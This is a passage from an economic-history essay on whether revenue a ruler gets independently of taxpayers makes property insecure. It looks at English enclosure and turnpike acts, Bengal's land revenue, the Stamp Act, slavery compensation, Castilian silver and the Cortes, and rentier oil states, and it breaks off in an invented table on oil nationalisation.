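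A turnpike act, by contrast, affected other people's rights. Parishes had mended their own roads with local labour, and travellers had used them free of charge. The act handed a stretch of road to a trust, usually of local landowners and merchants, who could charge tolls and borrow against them. A trust that needed land first bargained with the owner. If they could not agree, a commission set a price it considered fair and could compel him to sell. Neighbouring landowners, nearby towns and rival operators could all petition against the bill, and some won amendments or stopped it.

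In an open-field village, farmers owned strips of land scattered across large shared fields, and residents used common pasture, woods and waste. Enclosure replaced these with compact private farms. Without an act of Parliament, enclosing an entire parish required every landowner's agreement. Parliament gradually relaxed this standard, accepting the support of 90 per cent by the 1740s, 80 per cent by the 1750s and 75 per cent later in the century, according to Works in Progress' *The secret cause of the industrial revolution*.

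These percentages measured the value of land, not the number of owners. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) describes the procedure. The promoters fixed their petition to the church door on three summer Sundays, then sent Parliament a draft bill with a list of the owners, the value of each holding and whether its owner consented. A committee, mostly of members from the same or a neighbouring county, heard objections. About a fifth of enclosure bills failed. If the bill passed, commissioners (usually three) heard claims from anyone who said he had rights in the village and gave each successful claimant a plot in exchange for those rights. Those who disagreed could appeal to the county magistrates or the Court of Chancery.

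An invented village shows how much the counting rule mattered. Suppose its land is worth £1,000 a year, of which one landowner has £500, a second has £280, and twenty smallholders have £11 each. The two large owners hold

(500 + 280) ÷ 1,000 = 78 per cent

of the value, enough to meet a three-quarters standard even if all twenty smallholders object.

Parliament did overrule small owners. In 1738 it passed an act to enclose the common fields of Ashenden in Buckinghamshire, although a few owners had not agreed. *From Unanimity to Proportionality*, a 2013 history of the consent rules, quotes the act and records that these few included James and Mary Hynd, who owned a quarter share in a holding of no more than twenty acres.

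### Rights that only owners could change

Bogart and Richardson tested whether Parliament gave petitioners the acts they asked for or rationed them to suit itself. They reasoned that families and villages would want more acts when interest rates fell, because improvements were then cheaper to finance. A typical yearly drop in the real interest rate, of about five percentage points, went with roughly ten more enclosure acts, between five and six more acts for turnpikes and other public works, and two or three more estate acts. Acts that went through the same procedure but did not affect land, such as those naturalising foreigners, showed no such pattern.

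This is good evidence that people who petitioned could usually get an act. Bogart and Richardson also think that those who lost rights typically ended up as well off as before, because Parliament compensated them. Their earlier paper, *Institutional Adaptability and Economic Development* (Richardson and Bogart 2008), adds that Parliament favoured petitions that met little or no opposition. But their statistics count acts and do not measure what happened to people who lost rights under them.

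Access to Parliament was also unequal. *“To destroy the settlement of estate”?* (2019), a study of 65 estate acts from 1660 to 1702, finds that they were mainly for members of Parliament and their families. Access widened after 1688, but the new beneficiaries often had a member of Parliament as a trustee. Bogart and Richardson describe Parliament as answering "the public", which seems too broad a term for the people who could obtain these acts.

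Julian Hoppit, who thinks property was no safer after 1688, stresses compulsion. One of his examples, which Hodgson repeats, is Scotland's heritable jurisdictions, which were courts and offices that families owned and could sell or leave to their heirs. Parliament abolished most of them after the Jacobite rising of 1745, when some Highland chiefs had led their tenants against the Crown. It paid the owners about £150,000, much less than they had claimed.

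Hoppit is right if security means that nobody can alter a right without the owner's agreement. A British landowner could not be sure of keeping a particular field, but he could expect payment for it, and he knew that most of the people making the decision were landowners too. A landowner who lost a field to one turnpike might later promote another. Merchants whose bullion Charles I seized in 1640 had no comparable say in what happened to it. Bogart and Richardson conclude that Parliament protected the income from property but not the rights themselves, which seems to me the best description of what large landowners had.

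Even landowners' property was not perfectly secure. Jones (2013), in *Economics without history*, points out that England had no general land registry and that fear of lawsuits probably discouraged sales. He doubts that secure property explains the country's growth, because customary and public rights remained at risk long after 1688. Customary rights mattered most to people who owned little or nothing else.

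### Commoners

A commoner was someone with a right to use land that he did not own outright. Depending on the village, he might graze animals on the stubble after the harvest, cut turf or gorse for fuel, or dig clay and stone for building. Some commoners held these rights by deed or through owning a cottage. Others used the common because their families always had.

Enclosure acts extinguished both kinds of use, but commissioners compensated only the rights that people could prove. Between 1750 and 1830 Parliament passed more than 5,000 enclosure acts, which covered about a fifth of England. Works in Progress, which views enclosure favourably, says that nearly everyone gained land worth more than what they had before, but concedes that some people lost ill-defined common rights without adequate compensation.

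Smallholders with a sound title still had to pay their share of the cost of enclosure when it took place. Enclosure cost at least £12 an acre on average, including fences and new roads, so a farmer with 20 acres would have owed £240, almost five times his yearly income. If he could not borrow that much, he might have to sell the land the commissioners had just awarded him.

Villages that enclosed differed in other ways from those that did not, so simply comparing them would give a misleading estimate of enclosure's effects. Heldring and colleagues instead used how often Parliament had passed petitions from the 350 nearest parishes. A village was more likely to enclose where nearby bills usually passed, for reasons that should have had little to do with its own soil. They estimate that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 per cent in villages whose decision depended on their chances in Parliament.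 Their estimate for the average parish is 75 to 78 per cent smaller, a gain of about 10 or 11 per cent.

Land also became much less equally divided. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 if one person owns everything, rose by 0.22, where the average coefficient was 0.74. In Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire, three families owned 63 per cent of the parish after enclosure. The coefficient leaves out many commoners, such as labourers who kept a cow on the common but rented no land, because the records list only people who owned or farmed a plot.

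Historians disagree about how many labourers had such rights to lose. J. M. Neeson, quoted in First Things' *Enclosing England*, argues that enclosure "struck at the roots" of an economy in which poor families lived by several occupations. Leigh Shaw-Taylor thinks the effect was limited, because pasture rights often belonged to the more substantial farmers. If he is right, many of the poor were already excluded from the open fields, so enclosure took less from them, though their position was no more secure.

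Karl Marx described parliamentary enclosure as robbery, and the historian E. P. Thompson called it "a plain enough case of class robbery, played according to fair rules". Heldring and colleagues answer that most historians now find little corruption in the process, so words like "stolen" are inaccurate. Their argument answers Marx's charge better than Thompson's, because Thompson objected to the rules themselves. Property owners had written them, and honest commissioners could follow them exactly and still leave a family without fuel or grazing.

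Fewer than one in ten people could vote, and most commoners could not. They paid excise like everyone else and could not withhold it. *Enclosure as Internal Colonisation* (Griffin, 2023) compares the enclosure of England's wastes to the settlement of colonies, where newcomers treated land that others were using as though nobody owned it.

### Bengal's taxpayers

In 1765 the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, granted the East India Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and the neighbouring provinces of Bihar and Orissa, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. The Company, a London trading company with its own army, had defeated him and his allies the year before. The region was one of the richest in Asia, and Robert Clive, who negotiated the grant, expected the Company to clear about £1.65 million a year from it. From 1767 the British government took a share of £400,000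 a year.

Most of the money came from land. Peasants paid landholders called zamindars, who kept part and passed the rest to the Company's collectors. The Company used this revenue to buy cloth for sale in London, run its administration and pay its soldiers, most of them Indians under British officers. By the early nineteenth century, its armies across India numbered well over 100,000 men.

The people who paid for these soldiers had no assembly that could refuse the tax. They could hide part of a crop, move away or rebel. Peasants in Rangpur, in northern Bengal, rose against their revenue collectors in 1783, and the Company put down the revolt with troops that the revenue had paid for. The Company's shareholders could vote in London and Parliament could regulate the Company, but neither answered to the peasants. Bengal's land revenue was therefore independent revenue, as James II's taxes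 for life had been.

Paying taxes did little to protect Bengal's villagers in the famine of 1769–70. Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, reported that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, though later historians have suggested lower figures. Yet by his account the Company collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, because officials had kept it "violently" at its old level. They did this partly by charging surviving villagers for the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled.

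The Company eventually offered property rights to some of the people it relied on. In 1793 Lord Cornwallis, the governor-general, recognised the zamindars as owners of their land and fixed the tax on it permanently. He hoped, in line with the dependence argument, that secure owners would invest more. The Company kept its promise not to raise the tax, but it auctioned the estates of zamindars who paid late, and many estates changed hands in the years that followed. Peasants gained much less, because the settlement did little to limit the rent zamindars could charge them.

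### American colonists who refused

Parliament tried to tax its American colonies in the same year the Company gained Bengal. The Stamp Act of 1765 put a duty on newspapers, legal papers and playing cards to help pay for the army Britain kept in America after the Seven Years' War. Ministers expected it to raise about £60,000 a year, less than a twenty-fifth of what Clive hoped to clear from Bengal.

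The colonists had ways to resist the tax that Bengal's peasants did not. They elected assemblies, which already voted their local taxes, and nine colonies sent delegates to a joint congress in New York to protest. Crowds forced the men appointed to distribute the stamps to resign, so officials could hardly collect the tax anywhere. American merchants stopped ordering British goods. Exporters in Britain then petitioned Parliament for relief, and it repealed the act in March 1766. The exporters' petitions probably influenced Parliament more than the colonists' constitutional arguments did. If so, the colonists succeeded partly by hurting property holders Parliament listened to.

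Ministers replied that the colonists were no worse off than most people in Britain, who also paid taxes without having a vote. In their view, members of Parliament represented everyone. Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, pointed out in 1765 that a member who raised taxes on Britons without votes usually raised his own as well. If he taxed America, he paid nothing and might even reduce the tax burden at home. This is a strong argument against taxing the colonies, but a weaker defence of Parliament's treatment of British labourers, since members had chosen taxes that fell heavily on goods the poor bought.

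The next dispute was over who paid colonial officials. Several assemblies paid their governor's salary year by year and could withhold it when they disliked what he did. In 1767 Parliament put duties on tea, glass, paper, paint and lead, and planned to use some of the money to pay governors and judges directly. Colonists saw that these officials would then have less reason to listen to them. They boycotted British goods again, and in 1770 Parliament withdrew every duty except the one on tea.

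The tea duty connected the American dispute with the Company's troubles in Bengal. By 1772 military costs, falling tea sales and the aftermath of the famine had left the Company close to bankruptcy, with warehouses full of unsold tea. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and let it ship tea directly to America, where buyers would still owe the duty. In December 1773 a group of Bostonians threw 342 chests of the Company's tea into the harbour. Parliament closed the port and curtailed self-government in Massachusetts, and war began in 1775. In 1778 Parliament gave up the right to tax the colonies for revenue, but they had already declared independence.

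Paying for an army was not enough to protect the payer. Bengal's peasants had paid far more than the colonists, who had paid very little, but the colonists were able to refuse. They had assemblies to organise them, goods they could stop buying and, in the end, militias and a French alliance. An assembly's refusal would not have been enough alone, because Parliament was prepared to collect its taxes by force. The colonists' idea of consent also had limits. About a fifth of the people in the thirteen colonies were enslaved, many of them held as property by colonists who objected to paying a tax on tea without their own consent.

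### Slave owners in 1833

Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in August 1833, freeing more than 800,000 people. It agreed to pay £20 million in compensation to slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. It also required most of those freed to keep working for their former owners without wages, as "apprentices", for up to six years, although colonial legislatures ended this system in 1838.

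The whole £20 million was added to the national debt. Anson and Bennett (2022), in *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43*, describe it as an unprecedented peacetime addition. Financiers led by Nathan Rothschild and Moses Montefiore lent £15 million, and the government created another £5 million of 3.5 per cent stock. Owners in some colonies received this stock instead of cash. The official allocations for four of these colonies show how the payments worked.

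| Colony | People enslaved | Allocated to owners (£) | £ per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados | 82,807 | 1,734,353 | 20.9 |
| Mauritius | 68,613 | 2,112,632 | 30.8 |
| Cape of Good Hope | 38,427 | 1,247,401 | 32.5 |
| Virgin Islands | 5,192 | 165,143 | 31.8 |

The rates differed because commissioners based them partly on the prices at which owners had sold people in each colony during the 1820s. They valued all the enslaved people at about £45 million, so the owners received a little under half of that in money, as well as the unpaid labour.

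The slave owners' bargaining power came from their influence in Parliament and the colonial legislatures, not from having paid for Britain's army. Some owners sat in Parliament, and many other members had family or business ties to the colonies. Planters controlled the colonial legislatures, which had to pass laws to put abolition into effect. Ministers first offered the owners a loan of £15 million, which the owners' representatives negotiated into a grant of £20 million. In 1826, Ralph Bernal, a member of Parliament who owned people in Jamaica, had spoken of the wives and children who depended on this property. Opponents of Barnard's plan to cut the interest on the national debt had spoken similarly of widows and orphans.

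Owners argued that they had bought people under laws Parliament had upheld, and that if Parliament could cancel their rights without payment, no other property was safe. Many abolitionists accepted compensation because they doubted that abolition would pass without it. Others answered that nobody could rightfully own a person, and that if anyone deserved compensation, it was the people whose labour the owners had taken. Morally, this argument is much stronger than the owners', which relied on the laws that had created the wrong.

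Hodgson lists abolition as a dramatic case of the state making property less secure. Abolition did so in law, because Parliament ended a right that slave owners had expected to keep. But Parliament compensated them, much as it compensated landowners who lost fields to turnpikes. If property is secure when the state pays for what it takes, British property was fairly secure in 1833. That standard leaves out the enslaved, whom the law had treated as property and allowed to own very little, so a state could meet it while protecting slavery.

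Most owners who received stock soon sold it. Anson and Bennett traced £3.4 million of it, nearly all awarded to owners in Mauritius, the Cape and the Virgin Islands, and found that by 1844 almost none still belonged to the people who had been awarded it or had collected it for them. The government paid the interest to the investors who had bought the stock. Much of that money came from customs and excise, including the duties labourers paid on tea and on sugar grown by the people Parliament had just freed.

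## Castile's American silver

The kings of Castile had a large income that no assembly had to grant, which the Stuarts sought for decades. Castile was the largest Spanish kingdom, with about three-quarters of Spain's people. From the middle of the sixteenth century, the Crown received silver from Castile's American mines almost every year. Charles V, who ruled from 1516 to 1556, and his son Philip II, who ruled until 1598, fought France, the Ottomans, the Dutch and England. If independent revenue frees a ruler from property holders, it should have freed these kings.

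### The Cortes and the royal fifth

The Cortes was the assembly that voted Castile's taxes. Nobles and clergy had once attended, but after 1538 only the representatives of 18 cities did, most of them drawn from city councils. The Cortes therefore mainly represented the urban elite, including merchants and people who had lent to the Crown.

The king needed the Cortes to approve new taxes. He needed the cities' help even with the alcabala, an old sales tax. By law he could take 10 per cent of every sale, but he let the cities collect the tax and pay him a fixed sum, which came to only 2 or 3 per cent. He did not have enough officials to collect the tax himself, so he had to bargain with the cities for a larger sum.

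The Cortes had no say over silver. Private entrepreneurs could work mines in America if they traded only through Seville and paid the king the royal fifth, a flat 20 per cent of what they produced. The great mines at Potosí, in present-day Bolivia, and Zacatecas, in Mexico, began production in the late 1540s. Colonial income, nearly all of it from silver, made up about 15 per cent of Crown revenue in the third quarter of the sixteenth century. It peaked at 29 per cent in 1587–89, close to the share that oil and gas supplied in Indonesia around 2000.

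Besides silver, the king drew independent revenue from the Church, royal monopolies and the sale of local jurisdictions. Silver never supplied more than a third of his income, and he could not have fought his wars on it alone.

### Spending first and asking afterwards

According to *Institutions and the Resource Curse in Early Modern Spain* (Drelichman and Voth, 2008), silver mattered mainly because bankers would lend against it. The Crown borrowed through asientos and juros. An asiento was a short-term loan from a banker, usually German at first and later Genoese, at interest that could exceed 20 per cent. A juro was a perpetual bond with interest paid from a named tax, much like Britain's later funded debt.

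Philip II would take out an asiento to pay an army, expecting to repay it when the silver fleet arrived. As security he gave the bankers juros, which they could usually sell to Castilian savers. The Cortes did not have to approve any of this. In time, the interest on juros used up the taxes available to pay it. The king then suspended payment on the asientos and asked the Cortes for higher taxes. The war was already well under way, and Castile might lose it if the Cortes refused. The suspension had also reduced the incomes of many wealthy people in the cities, who probably preferred a tax rise to a long default.

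The Armada that Philip sent against England in 1588 shows why he needed loans as well as silver. It cost about 10 million ducats, roughly a year's Crown revenue at the end of the century. Even if silver made up 29 per cent of that revenue, it would have taken about three and a half years to pay for the Armada.

In the simple model of the ruler's choice, silver endangers property only if it replaces taxes and loans from the owners. But Philip taxed and borrowed more. Silver instead let him spend money before asking the cities for it, and by then a refusal would hurt them as well as him. The English Parliament prevented this in the 1690s by gaining a veto over new debt, a power the Cortes never had over asientos.

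Charles V had already used American treasure to bypass his subjects' opposition to a tax. In 1520 the Cortes voted money for his voyage to claim the crown of the Holy Roman Empire, but the cities alleged that he had bought votes, disowned their representatives and revolted. He could not collect the tax, so he paid for the fleet with gold plundered from the Aztecs.

The weakest step in Drelichman and Voth's argument is their claim that the Genoese would not have lent without silver. They show that short-term borrowing and treasure imports rose almost together under Charles, but two series that both grow over time often look related, and war would have increased borrowing anyway. Bankers lent to Charles II of England although he had no silver mines, and their loans helped him fit out a fleet before he stopped paying the bankers.

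By 1598 Philip II's outstanding juros alone came to seven years' revenue, while Charles II's suspended debt was a little more than a year of his ordinary revenue and Henry VIII never owed more than about two years' revenue. This comparison exaggerates the role of silver, since juros depended on taxes that the cities collected. Still, silver was probably a large part of why Philip could borrow so much before he had to ask the Cortes for help, even if other kings could use the same tactic on a smaller scale.

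### The suspension of 1575

The Dutch revolt against Philip raised his military costs and cut off taxes from the rebel provinces. On 1 September 1575 he suspended payment on the asientos. He then asked the Cortes to triple what the cities paid for the alcabala and threatened to collect the full 10 per cent himself if they refused. The representatives knew he lacked the officials to do it and held out for more than a year.

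Philip II's soldiers in the Low Countries went unpaid. In November 1576 they sacked Antwerp, a city loyal to him, and the revolt spread. The Cortes then agreed to double the tax payments and added an extra levy for the first two years. It won few concessions in return and no control over how the king spent the money. The fleet of 1577 brought the largest shipment of silver yet. Philip settled with his bankers that December, and they were lending again in 1578.

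The cities had been a more serious obstacle to Philip than this outcome suggests. *Debt policy under constraints* (Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley, 2014) argues that he could issue only as much long-term debt as the cities' taxes would cover. Each city paid the interest on its juros out of the taxes it collected and sent the king only what was left, so he could not easily stop the payments. This made juros credible and therefore cheap for him to issue. In the paper's account, each of Philip's financial crises began when he reached the limit on this debt, not because he had run short of cash.

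Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley go further in a second study, *Philip II against the Cortes and the credit freeze of 1575-1577* (2015), and argue that Philip aimed the 1575 suspension of payments at the cities rather than the Genoese bankers. The bankers had borrowed from Castilian banks, merchants and depositors to lend to the king. The study describes how Philip stopped paying the bankers but gave them legal protection from their own creditors. Credit froze across Castile, the commercial fairs stopped, and banks failed, including Pedro de Morga's bank in Seville, which went bankrupt in 1576. *The Castilian Public Banks and the Act of 1575* concludes that local banks and their clients suffered more than the bankers who had lent to the king.

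Drelichman and Voth put more weight on the danger of defeat, and Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley on the damage to trade. The cities faced both, so the two explanations are compatible. The credit freeze better explains why merchants in Castile, far from the fighting, would want a settlement.

The dependence argument also has a gap here. Philip needed the cities' money, and he got it partly by letting harm to their property continue until they paid. A depositor in Morga's bank had probably never chosen to lend to the king.

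### Private silver at Seville

The king was entitled to a fifth of the silver. Most of the rest belonged to merchants and other private owners, but the law required them to send it through the House of Trade in Seville, where royal officials held it before the owners could collect it. This made it unusually easy to seize. According to *Sanlúcar de Barrameda y el Nuevo Mundo* (2024), the officials handed over the silver as soon as the king ordered it. He first seized private silver this way in 1523, to pay for a campaign against the French at Fuenterrabía (Sardone 2019, *Forced loans in the Spanish Empire*).

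Charles V seized about 3.5 million ducats and Philip II about 8 million, according to estimates collected in Marcos Martín's *Formas extraordinarias de financiación de la Monarquía Hispánica* (2024). Philip's seizures averaged about 190,000 ducats a year, around 2 per cent of the Crown's annual revenue at the end of his reign. But a merchant could lose most of his working capital in a single seizure.

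The Crown called these seizures loans and compensated the owners with juros. Under Philip, owners commonly received 1,000 maravedís a year for every 14,000 taken, about 7.1 per cent. This cost him less than borrowing from bankers, and it treated the owners far better than Charles I treated the London merchants when he seized their bullion. But Seville's merchants said they could not trade with bonds. They bought more than half their cargoes on credit and had to repay their suppliers in cash.

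An owner could sell his juros, though often at a loss. In 1556 or 1557 Princess Juana, the regent of Castile, complained that investors preferred the juros given as compensation because they were cheaper than those the treasury was selling. The interest could also be late. In 1564 the merchants' guild wrote to Philip that men who had been rich eight or ten years earlier were now bankrupt because he had not properly paid what he owed on silver taken since 1556.

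Some owners received nothing for years. In 1587 Philip borrowed 247,225 maravedís, about 660 ducats, that belonged to the heirs of Luis de Quijada, and spent the money on ships. He later ordered repayment, but by the end of 1603 the heirs had still received none of it.

Two fleets reached Seville in September 1596, and the king withheld the private silver for months. In November he suspended payments to his bankers again. The merchants' guild warned that a seizure would ruin its members, but he eventually took 700,000 ducats, about a tenth of what had arrived for private owners that year. His Council of Finance reported that the owners had chosen which taxes would secure their juros and were very happy with them, and that many had bought more.

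Both sides had reasons to exaggerate, so the merchants' behaviour is better evidence than their complaints. Marcos Martín notes that some smuggled silver past the officials, while others kept it in America for fear of losing it. They would have had little reason to do either if juros had fully compensated them.

The terms became worse in the seventeenth century. Philip III made almost no seizures, but in 1621, as he lay dying, the Crown took an eighth of the private silver from the previous year's fleets and later repaid it in copper coin. In 1641 Philip IV took half the silver from one fleet. After protests he agreed to pay 150 in copper for every 100 in silver, but merchants who wanted to buy silver back had to pay 190:

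150 ÷ 190 = 0.79.

Merchants lost about a fifth of the value of the silver the king seized from them, even if he paid them promptly. The Crown stopped seizing private silver in this way after 1652, but it kept pressing the merchants for gifts and other payments.

The representatives in the Cortes protested whenever the king seized silver, and in 1596 they asked him to release it. He could ignore them because he did not need their consent. People who bought juros voluntarily were safer, since the cities paid their interest before the king received any of the tax. Henriques and Palma (2021) found in *Comparative European institutions and the Little Divergence, 1385-1800* that between 1500 and 1519 the Crown paid 7.14 per cent on juros, while private borrowers paid an average of 10.1 per cent. Castile did not yet cap interest rates, so the Crown's lower rate is good evidence that lenders trusted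 it. The difference in treatment between silver owners and voluntary lenders supports a narrow version of the dependence argument, in which owners were safest when someone on their side handled the money first.

But the cities' protection did not last. The Crown cut the interest on juros in 1621, and from 1635 it regularly kept part of what it owed. By then its income from silver was falling and it was fighting across Europe. Like the early Stuarts, the Spanish kings seized property when they were short of money. Silver did not prevent these seizures, because it helped to start wars that cost far more than it brought in.

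### Richer by 1600, poorer by 1750

Silver may also have harmed Spain's economy as a whole. *American treasure and the decline of Spain* (Charotti, Palma and Pereira dos Santos 2022, published in the *European Economic Review* in 2025) uses the synthetic-control method to estimate how Spanish incomes would have developed if Spain had not been the first country to receive the treasure. With this method, researchers combine other countries into a weighted average that tracks Spain closely before an event, and attribute any later gap between the two to that event.

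Charotti and colleagues compared Spain's income per head with a weighted average of England (73 per cent), Sweden (12 per cent), Italy (9 per cent) and France (6 per cent), chosen to match Spain from 1400 to 1500. Spanish income per head was close to 40 per cent above this comparison by 1600 and 40 per cent below it by 1750. On average, it was about 12 per cent above between 1550 and 1600 and 17 per cent below between 1650 and 1750. Their abstract, as revised in October 2025, keeps the figure for 1750 but gives none for 1600.

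These results fit the idea that silver weakened the Cortes and that bad government then made Spain poor, but they also fit an explanation that involves no politics. Silver reached Spain first and pushed up prices there, by as much as 200 per cent relative to the comparison countries. This made Spanish goods expensive abroad and foreign goods cheap in Spain. Wool exports through the port of Santander fell from 17,000 sacks a year to 605 within about half a century. Charotti and colleagues think both mechanisms made Spain poorer, but a single gap in income cannot show how much each contributed.

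The two mechanisms may also have reinforced each other. In *All that glitters*, Drelichman (2005) argues that when silver income fell, the Crown raised taxes, and skilled people escaped them by joining the nobility, which was largely exempt but produced little.

The gap may not measure the effect of silver. Campos (2023), in *Discussion*, a commentary for the Bank of Spain, points out that much else changed after 1500, including the arrival of American crops and the colonisation of America. The method would produce the same graph if it were used to estimate the effect of any of these changes. Silver also arrived gradually, and the comparison countries received differing amounts of it.

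The weight on England is another problem, because English incomes began to grow steadily after about 1650, so part of the gap in 1750 may reflect England's success more than Spain's failure. Charotti and colleagues repeated the exercise leaving out one country at a time and found a similar pattern for income per head, though with larger swings in the last century of the period studied. Their result for the total size of the economy did not hold without England. The study provides reasonable evidence that Spain boomed and then fell behind, but very little about whether independent revenue made property less secure.

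### How weak was the Cortes?

The defeat of the Armada left Philip in urgent need of money, and he went back to the Cortes. In 1590 it granted him new excises called the millones, but this time it attached conditions. Each grant lasted a fixed number of years. The cities collected the money and were supposed to hand it over only if the king had kept the previous agreement. A commission dominated by their representatives checked whether he had.

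Drelichman and Voth think these powers had little effect in practice. The commission never managed to stop the Crown from spending the money as it liked, and from the 1620s the king filled it with his own men. In 1647 the Council of Finance absorbed it. Henriques and Palma, by contrast, count Castile as having parliamentary oversight of extraordinary taxes from 1598 to 1664, and England only from 1667.

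They also compare how often the two parliaments met.

| Period | Years with a parliament in Castile | Years with a parliament in England |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1549 | 22 | 20 |
| 1550–1599 | 35 | 21 |
| 1600–1649 | 38 | 24 |
| 1650–1699 | 11 | 29 |

In the second half of the sixteenth century, when silver revenue peaked, the Cortes met in far more years than the English Parliament. The Cortes was also fairly effective. Between 1575 and 1599 about a third of the proposals that Castilian cities sent to the king became law, compared with 17 per cent of bills in England. From 1385 to 1600 the English Parliament did not refuse any tax its rulers requested, while the Cortes refused 2.4 per cent of them. England's rulers also relied more than Castile's on forced loans and similar demands until the middle of the seventeenth century.

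Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A king who needs taxes has to call a parliament, so frequent meetings can reflect heavy taxation as much as a strong parliament, as Henriques and Palma acknowledge. The Cortes reduced taxes mostly in the fifteenth century, and only twice, in 1596 and 1624, after the great silver mines had opened. Even so, their figures rule out the simplest account, that silver made Philip II an absolute ruler who could do without an assembly.

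The Cortes lost its power later. Only 8 per cent of the cities' proposals became law between 1600 and 1624, and the cities sent their last proposals in 1617. After 1664 the Cortes met only for ceremonies. By this time silver brought in less and the Crown depended more on taxpayers, so by the dependence argument the Cortes should have been gaining influence.

Drelichman and Voth argue that silver had allowed the Crown to build a system of government without effective checks, and that this system outlasted the money. This may be true, and it would explain the delay. But the conditions on the millones came at the height of the silver boom, when the Crown should have had least need to accept them. Philip accepted them because he had lost a fleet that cost a year's revenue. His successors needed money at least as badly, and they got it by taking over the commission that was supposed to hold them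 to their promises.

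## Oil revenue and the security of property

Silver never provided more than a third of the Castilian kings' revenue, so they always had to bargain with taxpayers. Modern oil exporters have come much closer to doing without taxpayers. In 2011, more than 90% of the Saudi government's revenue came from oil. If independent revenue makes property insecure, the effect should be easiest to see in states like this. They are also the usual comparison for a government that might one day fund itself from AI.

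Most research on oil states, however, is about democracy, and a country can have democracy without secure property or secure property without democracy. Voters may elect a government that takes over an oil company's wells, and families may keep their houses and shops for generations without having a vote.

### Rentier states

In a 1970 study of Iran, the economist Hossein Mahdavy described states that regularly receive large "external rents", which are payments from foreigners for something that costs the country little to supply, such as crude oil or passage through the Suez Canal. He called them rentier states. The term now usually means a state that lives mainly on income from a resource rather than on taxes on its people's work and trade. Mahdavy thought that a government that could expand its services without heavy taxes became unusually independent of its people.

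Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in a 1987 volume for IAI, an Italian research institute. Beblawi pointed out that in a rentier economy only a few people produce the rent, while the government receives most of it and everyone else lives off what the government spends. Luciani called a state an "allocation state" if it drew more than about 40 per cent of its revenue from oil or other foreign sources and spent heavily at home. He argued that someone who wants more money in such a state does better to seek favours from the ruler than to campaign for a parliament.

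Oil money could make a ruler less dependent on his subjects by letting him keep taxes low. As MERIP's *Libya's Revolution Revisited* (1986) explains, taxing a population requires rules, officials and at least grudging agreement about how much people should pay. An oil government needs only a few experts to negotiate with foreign companies, which in effect collect its revenue for it. Its subjects have little to bargain with if they want a parliament, and owners who pay no taxes cannot withhold them to punish a seizure.

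A ruler can also spend oil revenue on patronage, such as government jobs, cheap fuel and contracts. This may persuade people to accept having no vote, but its effect on property is less clear. A ruler who wants merchants' loyalty has a reason to leave their wealth alone. But if a merchant depends on state contracts, the ruler can cut off his income without seizing anything.

Oil revenue also pays for police and soldiers. Repression makes revolt harder, and fear of revolt helped restrain English kings after 1688. Repression therefore weakens both political voice and the protection of property, even where taxes are high.

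Kuwait's merchants kept their property after oil revenue arrived, but they lost much of their political influence. Around 1910 the ruler, Mubarak, raised taxes to pay for his military campaigns, and several leading pearl merchants left for Bahrain. He needed their money, so he gave up the new taxes to get them back. In 1938, under a later ruler, the merchants elected a council that claimed control of his revenue, but he dissolved it within months. The political scientist Jill Crystal argues that once oil money arrived, the ruling family bought the merchants out of politics. It gave them contracts, shielded them from foreign competitors and paid generous prices for their land.

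Muammar Qaddafi's government in Libya also lived on oil, but a law of 1978 gave rented houses to their tenants, and over the next few years the government closed most private shops and opened state supermarkets. Neither Libya's government nor Kuwait's needed its merchants' taxes, so fiscal independence cannot explain why Kuwait enriched its merchants while Libya ruined them. Kuwait's ruling family had governed alongside the merchants for two centuries, whereas Qaddafi and his fellow officers had taken power in a coup and regarded private traders as exploiters.

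### Does oil harm democracy?

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross published the best-known test of the theory. He compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that depended more on oil exports scored lower on a standard scale of democracy five years later, both inside and outside the Middle East. The result held after he allowed for differences in income, religion and earlier levels of democracy. He also found tentative evidence that low taxes, public spending and repression accounted for part of the gap.

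Ross's comparison has two weaknesses. Oil exports make up a large share of a poor country's economy partly because it produces little else, which may itself be a result of bad government. Countries also differ in ways that are hard to measure, such as how a colonial power ruled them, and these differences may explain both their dictatorships and their reliance on oil.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid both problems by following each country over time. They collected data on resource wealth going back to 1800 and tested whether countries became less democratic as they relied more on resources. They also compared oil producers with neighbours that had little oil, to estimate how the producers might have developed without it. They found no general tendency for resources to cause authoritarian rule, and some of their results suggested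 a small benefit to democracy. Venezuela, for example, became a democracy in 1958, after decades as a major oil exporter.

Andersen and Ross reply that Haber and Menaldo's long period hides a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then took over the industry or forced through better terms, just as prices rose sharply. When Andersen and Ross let the effect of oil differ before and after this change, they found in Haber and Menaldo's data that oil-rich dictatorships had become less likely to turn into democracies.

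The two findings can both be true, because oil may help a dictatorship survive longer without making existing democracies less democratic. Ross himself makes a similarly narrow claim in *Politics of the resource curse*, a review of the research, where he says that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. The reply seems convincing within its limits, but its evidence covers only a few decades, and many of the countries share a region.

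None of these studies measured whether property was secure. But if Andersen and Ross are right about the 1970s, many governments gained their independent revenue by taking property from foreign oil companies. In those countries, weak respect for owners' rights came before the oil income, so the income cannot have caused it.

### When governments nationalise oil

Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) found that governments were more likely to nationalise oil companies when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak. Their data covered nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2006.

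A calculation with invented numbers shows why a high oil price is dangerous for the company. Suppose the company pays the government a fixed 40 a year, and a state-run company would earn only 70 per cent as much profit because it would be less efficient.

| Oil price | Company's yearly profit before paying the government | Government's income if it leaves the company alone | Government's income if it takes over | Result |
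|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 40 | 35 | The company keeps the field |
| High | 100 | 40 | 70 | The government takes over |

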